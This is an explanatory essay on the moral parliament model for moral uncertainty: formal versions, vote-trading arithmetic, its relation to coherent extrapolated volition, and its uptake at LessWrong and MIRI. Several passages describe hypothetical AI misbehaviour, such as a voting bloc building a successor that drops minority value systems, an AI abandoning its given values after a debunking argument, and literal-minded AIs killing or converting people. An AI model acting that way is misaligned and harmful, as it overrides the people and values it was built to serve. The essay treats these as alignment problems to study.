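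If the person isn't willing to use lotteries, there may be no such sum. Suppose option A is worth 1 on one theory and 0 on the other, B is worth 0 and 1, and a compromise is worth 0.4 on both. Either A or B will score at least half of the total weight, whatever positive weights the theories are given, while the compromise will score only 0.4 of it. Newberry and Ord use a case like this to argue for the parliament. They think a compromise is more appropriate if A and B are each barely conscionable on one of the theories. Bargaining delegates can find such a compromise.

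The argument is strongest for someone who cares about how acceptable her final act is on each theory, and not only about its expected utility beforehand. A coin toss between A and B always ends in an act that is barely acceptable on one of the theories. But the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 on both, so someone who favours adding utilities could reply that the compromise looks inefficient.

### Ensemble stability

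Most of the thread concerned one person's moral choices, but one comment was about AI. Its author reported on two Boston workshops held under MIRIx, a programme of local research groups that MIRI supported. The participants had found a problem with parliamentary models that they couldn't solve, and called it ensemble stability. An AI governed by several value systems has ensemble stability if it will not build a successor that drops any of them.

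Suppose five value systems each have 20% of the votes in an AI that is designing a more powerful successor. Someone proposes a successor that serves only three of them. The delegates of those three vote in favour, the other delegates vote against, and the proposal passes by 60 to 40. In the successor, the delegates of two systems might then vote to drop the third in the same way.

This is worse for the minority than losing an ordinary vote, because afterwards it has no votes left to trade. A reply in the thread compared the proposal to forming a permanent majority bloc, except for its effect on the imagined lottery. Each ordinary vote has its own draw, so a minority can expect to win some of them, whereas a vote on the successor settles all future decisions with a single draw.

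The workshops considered two kinds of repair. One was to find a voting system that would reliably never approve such a successor, but nothing the participants tried worked. The other was to write a special rule for building successors, which needs a definition of "successor" without loopholes, and the participants found this hard. For example, an AI that isn't allowed to build a successor for three value systems might instead rewrite part of its own code, or give most of its resources to a separate program that serves those three. If every such step required unanimity, the delegates of any one system could also block harmless improvements.

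The reply in the thread suggested that delegates might agree in advance never to vote for these proposals. Suppose that bargaining among all five value systems gives each of them 40% of everything it could achieve, and that bargaining among three would give each of those 60%. Before the delegates know which three a proposal would favour, each system has a 60% chance of being included. If they believe the lottery is real, they also give the proposal a 60% chance of passing. Without a pact, each therefore expects

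0.6 × 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 37.6%.

This is slightly less than 40%, so they should all sign the pact. But if the delegates of three systems know that a proposal in their favour will come first, they expect 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52% without a pact, so they will refuse to sign. The reply anticipates this difficulty, saying that some delegates would reject the pact if they thought they could lock their opponents out first. Even if nobody knows the order, the pact fails in this example when a successor favouring three systems would give each of them more than about 67%.

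### Proportional chances voting

Two later papers gave the parliament more exact rules. Newberry and Ord kept the voting. Their delegates expect the imagined lottery of 2009, which the paper calls proportional chances voting. The paper is clearer about what delegates may do before they vote. They may trade votes across motions, agree on a compromise, or propose new options. Each delegate then has one vote on every motion.

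Newberry and Ord use common sense to judge what the delegates will agree on, as they did when they expected Kira's delegates to choose the lentil curry. The paper doesn't include a formula for this.

They also show that several rival methods are equivalent to parliaments with other rules. My Favourite Theory is a parliament in which the largest party has absolute power. Adding utilities corresponds to range voting, in which every delegate scores each option and the highest total wins, with no tactics or deals allowed. Different ways of comparing theories correspond to different rules about what scores the delegates may give. Bostrom and Ord's proposal differs from these rivals in that its delegates can bargain.

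Newberry and Ord accept the cycle that Cotton-Barratt described in 2014, but they consider it almost necessary for avoiding fanaticism. They rely on Nick Beckstead's proof that any method of choosing under uncertainty about facts must be reckless, timid or circular. A reckless method lets tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs dominate decisions. A timid one sometimes refuses to make a payoff very slightly less likely, however much larger the payoff would become. If the same holds for moral uncertainty, anyone who objects to the cycle must choose between recklessness and timidity.

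### The Nash solution in print

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replaced the voting with the Nash solution. They circulated a draft in 2019 and published the paper in 2024. In the draft, each theory's bargaining weight equals its credence. Dividing a theory into several identical versions makes no difference, because the versions' weights add up to the original weight. The main alternative they consider is maximising expected choiceworthiness, the philosophers' term for the sum of the theories' utilities weighted by credence.

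The draft leaves the disagreement point open. It could be a lottery among the theories' favourite options, the worst available result for each theory, or something independent of the options, such as doing nothing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't find any of these uniquely compelling.

The simplest result covers choices between two options. If failing to agree is as bad for each theory as its worst option, the solution is a lottery that gives each theory's preferred option a probability equal to the credence in that theory, whatever the stakes. With three or more options, the solution can be a compromise. Suppose option A is worth 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, C is worth 0 on the first and 1 on the second, and B is worth 0.7 on both. The solution is B as long as neither theory has a credence above 70%.

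Their most serious objection comes from the difference between having two options and having several. They return to someone with equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality, who must choose between killing one and letting two die, and must also choose where to donate. If she takes both decisions together, the Nash solution is the trade described earlier, in which she lets the two die and donates to reduce the risk of extinction. If she takes them separately, she should toss a fair coin for each, which leaves a one-in-four chance that she kills someone and gives the money to the homeless. Both theories consider that outcome terrible. The method is hard to use because its answer depends on which decisions are taken together, and nobody can consider every decision of a lifetime at once. Adding utilities doesn't have this problem if the theories treat the two issues as separate.

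They also examine the desire to divide one's donations. James is unsure whether reducing poverty or improving animal welfare does more good, and many people in his position would give something to both. The Nash solution can support this. It amounts to maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the theories' gains, so it avoids leaving any theory with very little. If James's credences are 60% and 40%, he should divide the money in the same proportion. But under the formula, this division scores no higher than a lottery that gives everything to one cause with a 60% chance and to the other with a 40% chance. People who want to divide their donations wouldn't usually be just as happy with the lottery, so although dividing the money is the right result, the formula seems to reach it for the wrong reason.

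The draft finds the Nash solution more resistant to fanaticism than adding utilities, but not immune. Suppose a theory with 99% credence assigns 1 to one act and 0 to another, while a theory with 1% credence reverses these values. If disagreement is worth −200 on the probable theory but only −0.5 on the improbable one, the solution is the act ranked higher by the improbable theory. The probable theory's delegates would lose so much from disagreement that they concede despite their larger weight.

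Greaves also lists an open problem in her slides. The method gives almost no guidance to someone who has any credence in a theory on which every outcome is equally good. No agreement gives that theory a gain, so the product is zero for every option. The formula includes such a theory even though a person could ignore it.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. They think defenders of bargaining would do best to appeal to worries about fanaticism. The comparison is closer than this may suggest, because the version they mainly have in mind normalises each theory's utilities over a set of options, and the result can depend on which options are in the set.

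The two papers deal with the thread's problems in different ways:

| Problem from 2014 | Newberry and Ord | Greaves and Cotton-Barratt |
|---|---|---|
| No exact rule for bargaining | Voting rule specified, bargaining left to judgement | Solved once someone chooses a disagreement point |
| Deathbed choice between A and B | A still wins by 51 to 49 | A lottery with a 51% chance of A |
| Cycle among three theories | Remains unless the delegates consider the decisions together | Each pair leads to a lottery, with odds of two to one that still form a cycle |
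| Successors that drop value systems | Not addressed | Not addressed |

The Nash solution could still provide the kind of rule that participants in the Boston workshops wanted. Suppose the delegates of the five value systems bargain over the whole future at once, starting from a lottery in which each system has a 20% chance of getting everything. No agreement can then leave any system with less than 20% of what it could achieve, which rules out a successor that serves only three. But if the delegates bargain separately over whether the successor should keep all five systems or only three, the same formula produces a lottery with a 60% chance of dropping the other two.

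## Whether the parliament competes with extrapolated volition or completes it

An AI's designers wouldn't necessarily have to choose between a parliament and CEV. They could arrange the two in at least four ways:

- A parliament inside CEV. The AI extrapolates everyone, and a parliament of extrapolated people decides what it does.
- A parliament as a fallback. The AI acts on extrapolated wishes where they agree and convenes a parliament only where they don't.
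- A parliament instead of CEV. The AI extrapolates nobody and follows a parliament of moral theories.
- A parliament above CEV. The view that an AI should follow humanity's CEV is one theory among several, with its own delegates.

### A disagreement that outlasts extrapolation

Suppose the AI must decide how to settle a distant group of galaxies that will soon be out of reach. It has extrapolated the volition of everyone alive and found that 60% want a small number of very rich lives there, while 40% want a vast number of modest ones. More thought wouldn't change anyone's mind. A mixed plan would create some worlds of each kind. Each side values its favourite future at 100, the other side's at 0 and the mixed plan at 60.

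The AI's designers disagree with most people. They have 80% credence in a moral theory that favours the modest lives and 20% in one that favours the rich lives. Each theory assigns the three futures the same values as its human supporters do.

Under the rules in Yudkowsky's 2004 essay, a clear and strongly felt split of 60 to 40 does not count as coherence, so the AI would choose neither future, which in this case means leaving the galaxies empty forever.

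### Seats for extrapolated people

If a parliament works inside CEV and everyone has an equal say, 60 delegates support rich lives and 40 support modest ones. Under the lottery assumption, if all the delegates vote for their favourite future, the first side expects 60 units and the second expects 40.

Both sides can do better by moving votes to the mixed plan in pairs, one from each side. Before a pair is moved, each side expects 1 unit from it, because one of the two votes is for its favourite. Afterwards each side expects 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 units. After 40 pairs have moved, the mixed plan has 80 votes and the rich future has 20, so the AI carries out the mixed plan.

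This arrangement requires the designers to know how to extrapolate people and what rules the delegates follow, but they don't need a list of moral theories or any credences. CEV's supporters have come closest to adopting this version. Yudkowsky recommended the parliament in 2012 for combining different volitions, and Arbital mentions it when discussing conflicts between people.

The weights come from counting people, so somebody has to decide whom to count. A commenter on the Arbital article listed several alternatives to an equal share for everyone alive. One might weight people by their present influence, or include everyone who has ever lived, future generations, or every creature whose wishes an AI could extrapolate. The commenter didn't think any of these was natural enough to end the argument. If the purpose is to prevent a fight over AI, one could instead give everyone just enough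 influence to have no reason to oppose the project. Equal shares give almost every researcher, investor and regulator a reason to oppose it, since these people would have far less influence than they do now.

The choice matters in the example because the people who would live the modest lives don't exist yet, so they have no seats. Like animals under CEV, they would depend on extrapolated humans to protect their interests or give them a vote. In a parliament of theories, a theory that values future lives has delegates even if few living people accept it.

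Extrapolated people might also change their wishes if they knew how the AI would use those wishes. Someone who expects a negotiation, for example, has a reason to become more stubborn. Arbital addresses this problem for the veto it gives the project's contributors. If an extrapolated person worries about the veto, the AI is to extrapolate her without that worry. Designers could try the same for a parliament, although separating a person's strategy from her values may be difficult.

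### A parliament for the remaining disagreements

A fallback parliament offers fewer opportunities for blackmail, because the AI first acts on everything people agree about and leaves the parliament fewer decisions to make. Suppose nearly everyone wants the AI to prevent human extinction. If a parliament decided everything, one side could threaten to vote against preventing extinction unless it got its way on what to do with the galaxies. With a fallback parliament, the AI would already have decided to prevent extinction.

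But settling the agreed questions first also prevents some fair trades. Suppose the AI treats 90% support as agreement. If 91% of people want rich lives in a region, the AI provides them. The other 9% might have been willing to give way on ten other questions to keep that one region for modest lives, but they never get to offer this. If 11% had opposed the plan, the question would have gone to the parliament, where they could have made their offer. The designers have to choose a threshold, and minorities just too small to prevent agreement lose their bargaining power on that question.

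The designers also have to decide who sits in the parliament. If extrapolated people hold the seats, the example again ends in the mixed plan. They could instead give seats to moral theories in proportion to their own credences, which leads to a different result.

### Seats for moral theories

When a parliament of theories replaces CEV, the designers' credences give 80 delegates to the theory that favours modest lives and 20 to the other. The same exchange of votes now stops after 20 from each side, because the smaller group has no more votes to trade. The modest lives win with 60 votes to the mixed plan's 40. Even on the best terms the minority could get, the mixed plan would only tie at 50 votes, because the majority would do better to refuse any trade that gave the plan more.

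The AI therefore creates the future that 60% of humanity opposes. The parliament also protects the minority theory badly. Its delegates believe they have improved their prospects from 20 units to 24, but they get nothing. They might have done better with more decisions on the agenda, but a minority can't rely on a parliament to find a compromise on each question.

The arrangement works without a model of billions of human minds and can always give an answer, however deeply the theories disagree. But the designers have to supply a list of theories and a credence for each.

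Newberry and Ord offer little help in choosing these, because their paper is about one person's decisions and doesn't discuss AI. They take the person's options and credences as given, as writers on moral uncertainty usually do. This is reasonable when she is deciding what to have for dinner, since the credences are her own, but an AI that acts on behalf of everyone has no such credences to start from.

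They also acknowledge that specifying the parliament fully may be "roughly equivalent to solving the problem of ideal governance". For a single person this is mainly a theoretical worry, because she can use common sense where the rules give no answer. The designers of a powerful AI would need to solve much of that problem, because the rules might actually govern people.

Newberry and Ord suggest that the parliament may be a better practical method than adding up utilities, even if adding is the correct standard, because people can imagine a debate more easily than they can calculate how much is at stake on each theory. This argument also applies poorly to machines, since a superintelligence may not need an easier method.

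Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler tried a version of this arrangement in a small experiment with language models. Their paper, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed an "Automated Moral Parliament" with delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each delegate combines three models. One writes an answer to a moral question, another revises the other delegates' answers to make them more acceptable to the delegate's theory, and the third scores every answer from 0 to 1. The system weights each score by the credence in that delegate's theory and picks the answer with the highest total.

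According to Ouwerx and colleagues, the delegates believe that a lottery will decide. But Ouwerx and colleagues specify a weighted sum for choosing the answer, a method that Newberry and Ord class as a rival to their own parliament. In the example, the modest lives would score 0.8, the mixed plan 0.6 and the rich lives 0.2.

Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring. They showed Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 answers that people had scored under each theory, then asked the models to score 20 more. The models' errors were 57.3% smaller than with a simple prompt without examples. This is evidence that language models can learn to imitate people's judgements of what a theory implies. The study didn't test whether a parliament makes better decisions, and the designers would still have to choose the theories and credences.

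### CEV as one theory among several

Designers who are unsure whether an AI should follow CEV could treat that as another moral question. If they have 50% credence that it should, and divide the rest between their two theories in the same ratio as before, CEV gets 50 delegates, the theory that favours rich lives gets 10, and the theory that favours modest lives gets 40.

How CEV's delegates vote depends on whether CEV includes a rule for disagreements. If it includes a parliament of people, that parliament recommends the mixed plan, and CEV's 50 delegates vote for it. The other two groups can still gain by moving ten votes each to the mixed plan, which then wins by 70 to 30. If CEV has no such rule, its delegates vote to wait. The other two groups may exchange votes as before, but waiting still has the most votes, and the galaxies stay empty. Giving CEV seats in the moral parliament therefore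 doesn't remove the need to complete CEV.

The result also depends on the designers' confidence in CEV. With the same one-for-one exchange, the mixed plan wins only if CEV has more than a sixth of the seats. Below that, the designers' preference for modest lives prevails again. The designers also need a reason to treat this parliament as the right way to resolve their doubts about CEV. This is a form of the regress that Hanson raised with Bostrom in 2009.

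| Arrangement | What the designers must know | Who or what has seats | Where the weights come from | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside CEV | How to extrapolate people, and the bargaining rules | Extrapolated people | A head count, by the designers' choice | Mixed plan, 80 to 20 |
| Fallback | The same, and when to call the parliament | People or theories | A head count or the designers' credences | Mixed plan with people, modest lives with theories |
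| Instead of CEV | A list of theories, credences in them, and the bargaining rules | Moral theories | The designers' credences | Modest lives, 60 to 40 |
| Above CEV | All of these, and a credence in CEV | Theories, including CEV | The designers' credences, and a head count within CEV | Mixed plan, 70 to 30 |

The parliament competes with CEV only when moral theories hold seats that extrapolated people would otherwise have. When extrapolated people hold all the seats, the parliament gives CEV a way to handle their disagreements. The two cases are easy to confuse because the bargaining rules can be the same in both.

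### Finding out what to value

In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom made a general case against building the designers' current moral opinions into an AI. No ethical theory has the support of a majority of philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. Designers who gave a superintelligence their favourite theory would probably make a mistake that nobody could correct. He recommended "indirect normativity", in which the designers specify a way of finding out what the AI should value and leave as much of the reasoning as possible to the AI, which will be better at it.

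A parliament of theories reduces the danger of choosing a single wrong theory, but it is still based on present opinions, so a theory that nobody has thought of has no delegates. The designers could reserve seats for undiscovered theories, but no one would know how those delegates should vote. CEV can in principle reach moral views that nobody holds today, as long as extrapolation would lead people to them.

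CEV may also give people less to fight about. Bostrom imagined a member of the Afghan Taliban and a member of the Swedish Humanist Association, who would each regard the other's ideal future as a disaster. If the first group to build the AI could impose its own values, each would have a strong reason to race or sabotage the other. But both might accept CEV, because each expects that people who knew more and thought more clearly would agree with him. If the AI were instead given a list of credences, they could dispute the exact numbers.

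Arbital makes a similar point about two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would accept an AI with the other's figure built in, and a figure halfway between would satisfy neither of them. But they could agree to give the AI sound rules for learning from evidence and let it work out the mass. The article adds that this is easier to agree on before the AI has produced an answer.

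The comparison with the physicists is persuasive for disagreements that better reasoning would resolve. It helps much less with the galaxies, where extrapolation is complete and people still disagree. The two sides need the AI to choose a future, not to believe something halfway between their views, and many of them may prefer the mixed plan to a serious risk of getting nothing. CEV then needs some rule, even if the rule is to do nothing, and a bargain is a reasonable candidate.

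CEV's supporters can reply that its rule needn't be permanent, because extrapolated people could rewrite it. Designers could also let a parliament of theories change its credences and rules, but its delegates may oppose any inquiry that could cost them seats, and a majority may drop the minority. Extrapolated people could do this too, since the 60% might vote to abolish the parliament and get the whole future. Letting people change the rules makes the designers' errors easier to correct but leaves minorities less safe.

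### Moral rightness and moral permissibility

Bostrom compared CEV with two other goals in the same chapter. An AI with one of them, moral rightness, would use its superior intelligence to find out what is morally right and then do it. Its designers wouldn't have to make some of the choices that CEV requires, such as whose wishes to extrapolate and how much agreement to require. The result also wouldn't depend on humanity's extrapolated wishes being good. But the designers would have to convey to the AI what "morally right" means, and there may be no moral truth for it to find. Bostrom suggested that an AI that concluded there was none could follow CEV instead or shut itself down.

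The answer could also be very demanding. If the right thing to do is maximise pleasure, the AI might turn all the matter it could reach, including human bodies, into structures that produce as much pleasure as possible. Bostrom pointed out that it could do almost as much good by leaving people the Milky Way and using the rest of the accessible universe, by his rough count a hundred billion galaxies, for pleasure.

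A parliament would probably reach the same compromise between a theory that demands everything and one that favors a good future for humanity. The first theory's delegates would give up very little by leaving people one galaxy, and the second's would gain nearly everything they care about. Bostrom instead relied on the goal of moral permissibility, under which the AI would take the morally permissible action that humanity's CEV prefers. Leaving people the Milky Way may be permissible even if it isn't the best possible act. If the instruction turned out to be badly confused, or if there were no moral facts of the kind it assumes, the AI would shut down safely.

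None of these goals uses a parliament. If an AI could discover the moral truth, it would have little need to weigh theories by their credence. If it remained unsure, it would need some way to act, but Bostrom didn't offer the parliament as another candidate goal. In the example, an AI that aimed at moral rightness would try to find out which future is better, using the 60% and the 40% only as evidence. One that aimed at moral permissibility might find all three futures permissible. It would then have to consult CEV, and the disagreement would return.

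At the end of that year, Bostrom's *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014) described CEV as a candidate for the ideal solution but "currently far beyond our ability to code". He looked for simpler goals that might still produce an acceptable future. One idea was for an AI to follow the instructions it believed superintelligences elsewhere in the universe would give. To combine their advice, the AI could simulate representatives of them, securely isolated from the world, who would negotiate a joint proposal. The AI should count only superintelligences that had arisen independently, so that none could gain influence by copying itself. A parliament of extrapolated people would need a similar rule if people could copy themselves.

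Bostrom also considered giving an AI a mixture of several goals. Suppose we value duck-like things but don't know whether that means walking like a duck or quacking like one. If we pick one meaning at random, we have an even chance of getting a worthless future. An AI that values both might find something that satisfies both reasonably well. He thought this especially promising for human values that a small share of the universe's resources would satisfy, because giving those values some weight matters more than giving them all of it.

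Like the parliament, a mixture of goals avoids relying entirely on one answer. But it has no delegates to bargain, so the designers have to decide how much each goal counts relative to the others. If they add the two theories' values for the galaxies, weighted by credence, the modest lives score 80 and the mixed plan 60. A mixture favours a compromise only if the compromise scores high enough on the designers' chosen scale.

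### Later proposals and the debate about metaethics

Some later proposals use a parliament more for caution than for bargaining. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) examined arguments that our values are unjustified because evolution shaped them without regard to moral truth. A capable AI that encountered such an argument might abandon the values its designers had given it. They wanted AIs to err on the side of changing their values too little, because a catastrophic change would be worse than failing to make a justified one.

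They suggested giving power to a group of AIs with very different outlooks, which could act only when a large share of them agreed. An argument that misled one member would be less likely to mislead all the others. As a test, they imagined three copies of OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The copies might represent a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality, and might also disagree about the nature of morality. They would read invented evidence against the human belief that early death is bad, then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget. The group would act only if all three agreed.

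This is closer to CEV's requirement of coherence than to Bostrom and Ord's model. The members don't have seats in proportion to anyone's credence and needn't offer one another compromises. If the group had to be unanimous about the galaxies, one member who insisted on modest lives could block the mixed plan. Dale and Saad regard inaction as a mistake that people can correct later, but people couldn't correct it for galaxies that are about to pass out of reach.

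*Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) proposes combining many value systems with fixed limits on what an AI may do. The AI would have to preserve the people and institutions that moral philosophy needs in order to keep developing, and guarantee a minimum of welfare to beings who already matter morally. Within those limits, it would spread its credence over a wide range of value systems and revise it as people had new moral experiences or found new arguments. It would change its credences no more than the new information required.

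For example, suppose an AI has credences of 50%, 30% and 20% in three value systems, and a new argument justifies raising the last to 40%. The AI would reduce the other two to 37.5% and 22.5%, keeping their ratio at five to three. This partly answers the objection that a parliament of theories preserves its designers' opinions. But someone still has to decide what counts as a moral discovery and how far it should move the credences.

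The outcome also depends on the AI's initial credences. If it began with equal credence in the two theories about the galaxies, each theory would have 50 delegates, and they could agree unanimously on the mixed plan. If it counted four versions of the theory that favours modest lives as separate theories, each of the five theories would start with 20%. That would recreate the designers' 80 to 20 split, and the modest lives would win.

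In 2025, the LessWrong post *Reminder* argued that nobody has a complete and consistent moral framework that everyone could accept, so there is none to build into an AI. It favoured dividing control over AI among many people instead, so that no one could decide alone. A commenter named several research programmes as successors to CEV, including June Ku's MetaEthical.AI, Vanessa Kosoy's superimitation and Tamsin Leake's QACI.

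Wei Dai, who had compared bargaining with expected utility in 2010, replied to the post with a draft on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. He thought AI researchers tended to imagine helping people like themselves, who are unsure of their values and want to reflect on them. An AI could keep such people safe and give them time to think. But many people show little interest in careful reflection, and ordinary social contact can change their apparent values in arbitrary and extreme ways. Dai feared that giving these people enormous power could be as disastrous as a takeover by an AI with bad goals, because the future would depend on essentially random values.

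Extrapolation is supposed to supply the reflection these people haven't done. But if someone's values could develop in almost any direction, extrapolating them will produce a very wide range of possible selves. A parliament of those selves would reach a decision, but the decision might mostly reflect the accidents that shaped each one.

Dai also objected to basing an AI's design on a controversial theory of metaethics, and he mentioned Yudkowsky as someone who believed he had solved metaethics. The objection applies to CEV if its justification depends on the claim that "right" means what a person would want after extrapolation. This gives some support to placing a parliament above CEV, because designers who doubt that claim could then give CEV only some of the seats. Dai didn't propose this, and such a parliament would also make assumptions about how to act under moral uncertainty.

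He thought people should wait to commit to basic assumptions until they have explored many more arguments, perhaps with much greater intelligence. A commenter who rejects objective moral truth answered that reflection never ends unless one accepts some assumptions, and that waiting also has drawbacks. Early choices about how to reflect may determine the result, so someone may reasonably trust a firm moral conviction more than the procedure meant to test it. But the commenter agreed that it was fair to criticise those who assume CEV is well defined for everyone and have no backup plan in case it isn't.

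## How far LessWrong and the Singularity Institute adopted the parliament

People can mention the parliament without using it, and use it in an argument without believing that it is the right method. One person can endorse it without anyone else at the same institute doing any work on it. The evidence about LessWrong and SIAI therefore needs sorting by how much each writer did with the idea:

- mentioning it, by describing it or linking to it
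- using it to draw a conclusion about something else
- endorsing it as the best method for some purpose
- making it part of a research programme or of a design for an AI

### Mentions on LessWrong

LessWrong's wiki entry on moral uncertainty, as last edited in October 2021, accurately summarises Bostrom and Ord's model in a short paragraph, including the lottery assumption, but doesn't recommend the model. The preceding paragraph describes maximising expected moral value as a better approach than following the most probable theory, and comparing values between theories as an open problem.

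The entry also lists related posts with their scores, which readers determine by voting for or against them. Four of these posts deal with the parliament:

| Post | Date | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei Dai on value uncertainty and the singleton | January 2010 | 13 | 31 |
| Kevin's link to Bostrom's 2009 post | March 2012 | −5 | 8 |
| Daniel Dewey's attempt to find exact rules | September 2014 | 36 | 74 |
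| Wei Dai on whether the universe is too small to care about | October 2014 | 91 | 17 |

The negative score for Kevin's link suggests that the parliament had no devoted following on the site in 2012, but it is poor evidence that readers rejected the idea. They may have seen no need for a link to a three-year-old post that many of them already knew.

In a LessWrong thread that collected open problems, one contributor asked how to apply Bostrom and Ord's solution in practice if it was right. Someone replied that it couldn't be right, because a parliament needs a rule for combining votes and the rule largely determines the result. If 60 delegates face 40 over ten equally important decisions, majority rule gives the 60 all ten, while sharing decisions in proportion to votes gives them six. The critic thought the parliament itself was supposed to choose between such outcomes.

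Bostrom had specified a rule, so a user of his model wouldn't be stuck here, but the criticism still applies to his reasons for choosing it, which the parliament can't supply. Another participant replied that people can accept the axioms of decision theory without first deciding which choices they want the axioms to produce. This participant regarded the parliament as an "intuition pump", a thought experiment that helps people notice what they believe, and suggested modelling it with cooperative game theory, the study of binding agreements.

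In 2019 Richard Ngo, who also wrote on LessWrong, asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether anyone had explored the moral parliament thoroughly. He wrote that effective altruists mentioned it a lot, but he couldn't find a paper that developed it. The most cited source was still Bostrom's blog post, then ten years old, and he had otherwise found only Greaves's slides and Dewey's thread.

### Using and endorsing the model

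Dai made the most use of the parliament in arguments about other subjects. In 2010 he compared it with expected utility, and in October 2014 he applied it to how much to care about "astronomical waste", the loss of the enormous number of lives that a future civilisation could support.

Suppose someone has equal credence in total utilitarianism and egoism, and thinks the universe is equally likely to be large enough to support a vast number of future people or small enough to support far fewer. Getting their way is worth a million units to the utilitarian delegates in the large universe and 1 unit in the small one. For the egoists it is worth 1 unit in either. If each side has half the votes in both cases, the utilitarians expect about 250,000 units and the egoists 0.5.

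The egoists and the utilitarians can both do better by trading. If the egoists get all the votes in the small universe and the utilitarians get 90% of the votes in the large one, the utilitarians expect 450,000 units and the egoists 0.55. But if the agent then learns that she lives in the small universe, egoism decides everything, although her credence in it is still only 50%.

She never held this negotiation, and it is unclear why a bargain her delegates would have made should bind her. The veil of ignorance in Dewey's thread raises a similar question. But the argument shows that the parliament could matter a lot in practice, because following it might mean that someone who cares about the distant future should spend her money on herself. Dai's post had the highest score in the table. Readers can vote for an interesting argument without accepting its premises, so the score is weak evidence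 of how many of them used the model.

William MacAskill, who later wrote *Moral Uncertainty* with Bykvist and Ord, gave the parliamentary model a qualified endorsement in a 2012 LessWrong comment. Answering a reader's question, he said that people don't need the model when they can compare stakes across theories, because expected utility is enough. When they can't, he thought "something like the parliamentary model" was right, but called it "more of a suggestion than a concrete proposal".

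Instead of a parliament, MacAskill preferred to rescale the utility functions of incomparable theories to have equal variance, then maximise expected value. Cotton-Barratt's test case in 2014 showed that any even-handed rule of this kind can choose differently from bargaining delegates. MacAskill therefore endorsed Bostrom and Ord's aim for the parliament but proposed another way to achieve it.

Yudkowsky went further the same year and recommended Bostrom's parliament as the best model so far for combining the volitions that extrapolation might produce. This is the clearest endorsement by anyone at SIAI, though he made it only in a comment.

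### The institute's own publications

SIAI's published papers on machine ethics are a better guide than comments to what it presented as its work. In *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, a paper for a Tokyo conference held nine months after Bostrom's post, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) argued that the usual methods for making robots behave ethically would fail for a superintelligence. Designers of ordinary robots can test them in realistic conditions, correct them gradually and rely on humans to remain more powerful. A superintelligence might rewrite itself, overpower people or encounter situations that nobody had tested. It would therefore need explicit goals, with "values that fully reflect those of humanity".

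The paper doesn't mention the parliament or discuss what to do if nobody knows which moral theory is correct. It cites Bostrom on superintelligence but not on moral uncertainty. Since the paper is only three pages long and isn't about combining values, the omission is weak evidence of a lack of interest in the idea.

At the same conference, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton presented a paper much closer to Bostrom's subject. *Which consequentialism?* (2009) examined how widely consequentialist theories differ and what this means for building one into a machine. LessWrong's summary of the paper, *Moral divergence*, lists several open choices, including whether to add people's utilities or average them. Bostrom had used the same choice in January to introduce the parliament. Shulman and colleagues concluded that machine ethics must draw on moral psychology. According to the summary, they doubted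 that philosophical debate would produce a consensus, and they feared that an AI with an explicit theory would ignore any informal intuition its designers had failed to include.

That fear applies to a parliament of theories as well, because no delegate would represent such an intuition.

Nick Tarleton, one of the three, published a paper on CEV with the institute in 2010. He argued against programming any particular normative theory into an AI and wanted a system that would discover what goals people would, on reflection, want it to have. In the variant described earlier, extrapolated people negotiate a joint utility function, much like a parliament inside CEV. The resemblance doesn't show that he took the idea from Bostrom and Ord, because people had studied bargaining for decades and this negotiation requires neither credences in moral theories nor an imaginary lottery.

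*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) contains the institute's most detailed discussion of the subject in these years. Muehlhauser and Helm imagined an all-powerful genie that will return in fifty years, accept one consistent set of moral principles and enforce it literally throughout the universe forever. A genie told to maximise pleasure might fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat a single pleasant experience, and one told to minimise human suffering might painlessly kill everyone. They concluded that nobody had yet found a moral theory that would be safe to give the genie, and recommended extrapolating people's values, with CEV as their example.

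They didn't consider giving the genie several moral theories and telling it to let a delegate for each one bargain with the others. This might avoid the worst results, but the genie would need exact rules for the bargaining, which nobody had, and each delegate would still pursue a literal version of her theory.

A footnote in the chapter discusses how to combine preferences after extrapolation, the problem for which Yudkowsky recommended the parliament. Arrow's theorem is a serious obstacle only if one knows how people rank their options but not how strongly they prefer them. Muehlhauser and Helm thought neuroscience might help, because the brain seems to encode strength of preference and not just rank. This would give each person a utility function, but no common scale for comparing one person's preferences with another's. If Mara's neurons fire twice as fast as Theo's for everything she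 likes, it doesn't follow that she wants everything twice as much. The parliament was designed to work without such comparisons, so it would have been relevant here.

The chapter doesn't mention the parliament or Ord, although its bibliography includes seven works Bostrom wrote or co-wrote. This omission is harder to dismiss than the one in the three-page paper, especially as Muehlhauser used a parliament of possible selves in his LessWrong post on personal CEV that year. Timing may partly explain it, because the LessWrong thread *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, 'The Singularity and Machine Ethics'* links to a version dated 26 February 2012, and he may have settled the chapter's argument before he became interested in the parliament. One reader of the draft complained that it discussed the problem at length but said very little about what solutions need to look like.

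The post on personal CEV, which MIRI republished in 2013, is also the clearest example of the parliament in the institute's publications. But Muehlhauser and his co-author didn't propose building a parliament.

MIRI's technical agenda of 2014–15 is the best place to look for a research programme. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, divides the work into highly reliable agent designs, error-tolerant designs, and value specification. The part on reliable agents has sections on realistic models of the world, decision theory, uncertainty about logical facts, and how an agent can trust a more intelligent successor. Moral uncertainty, CEV and the parliament appear in none of the technical headings. Headings show only what the institute chose to emphasise, but the parliament was evidently not one of its main research topics.

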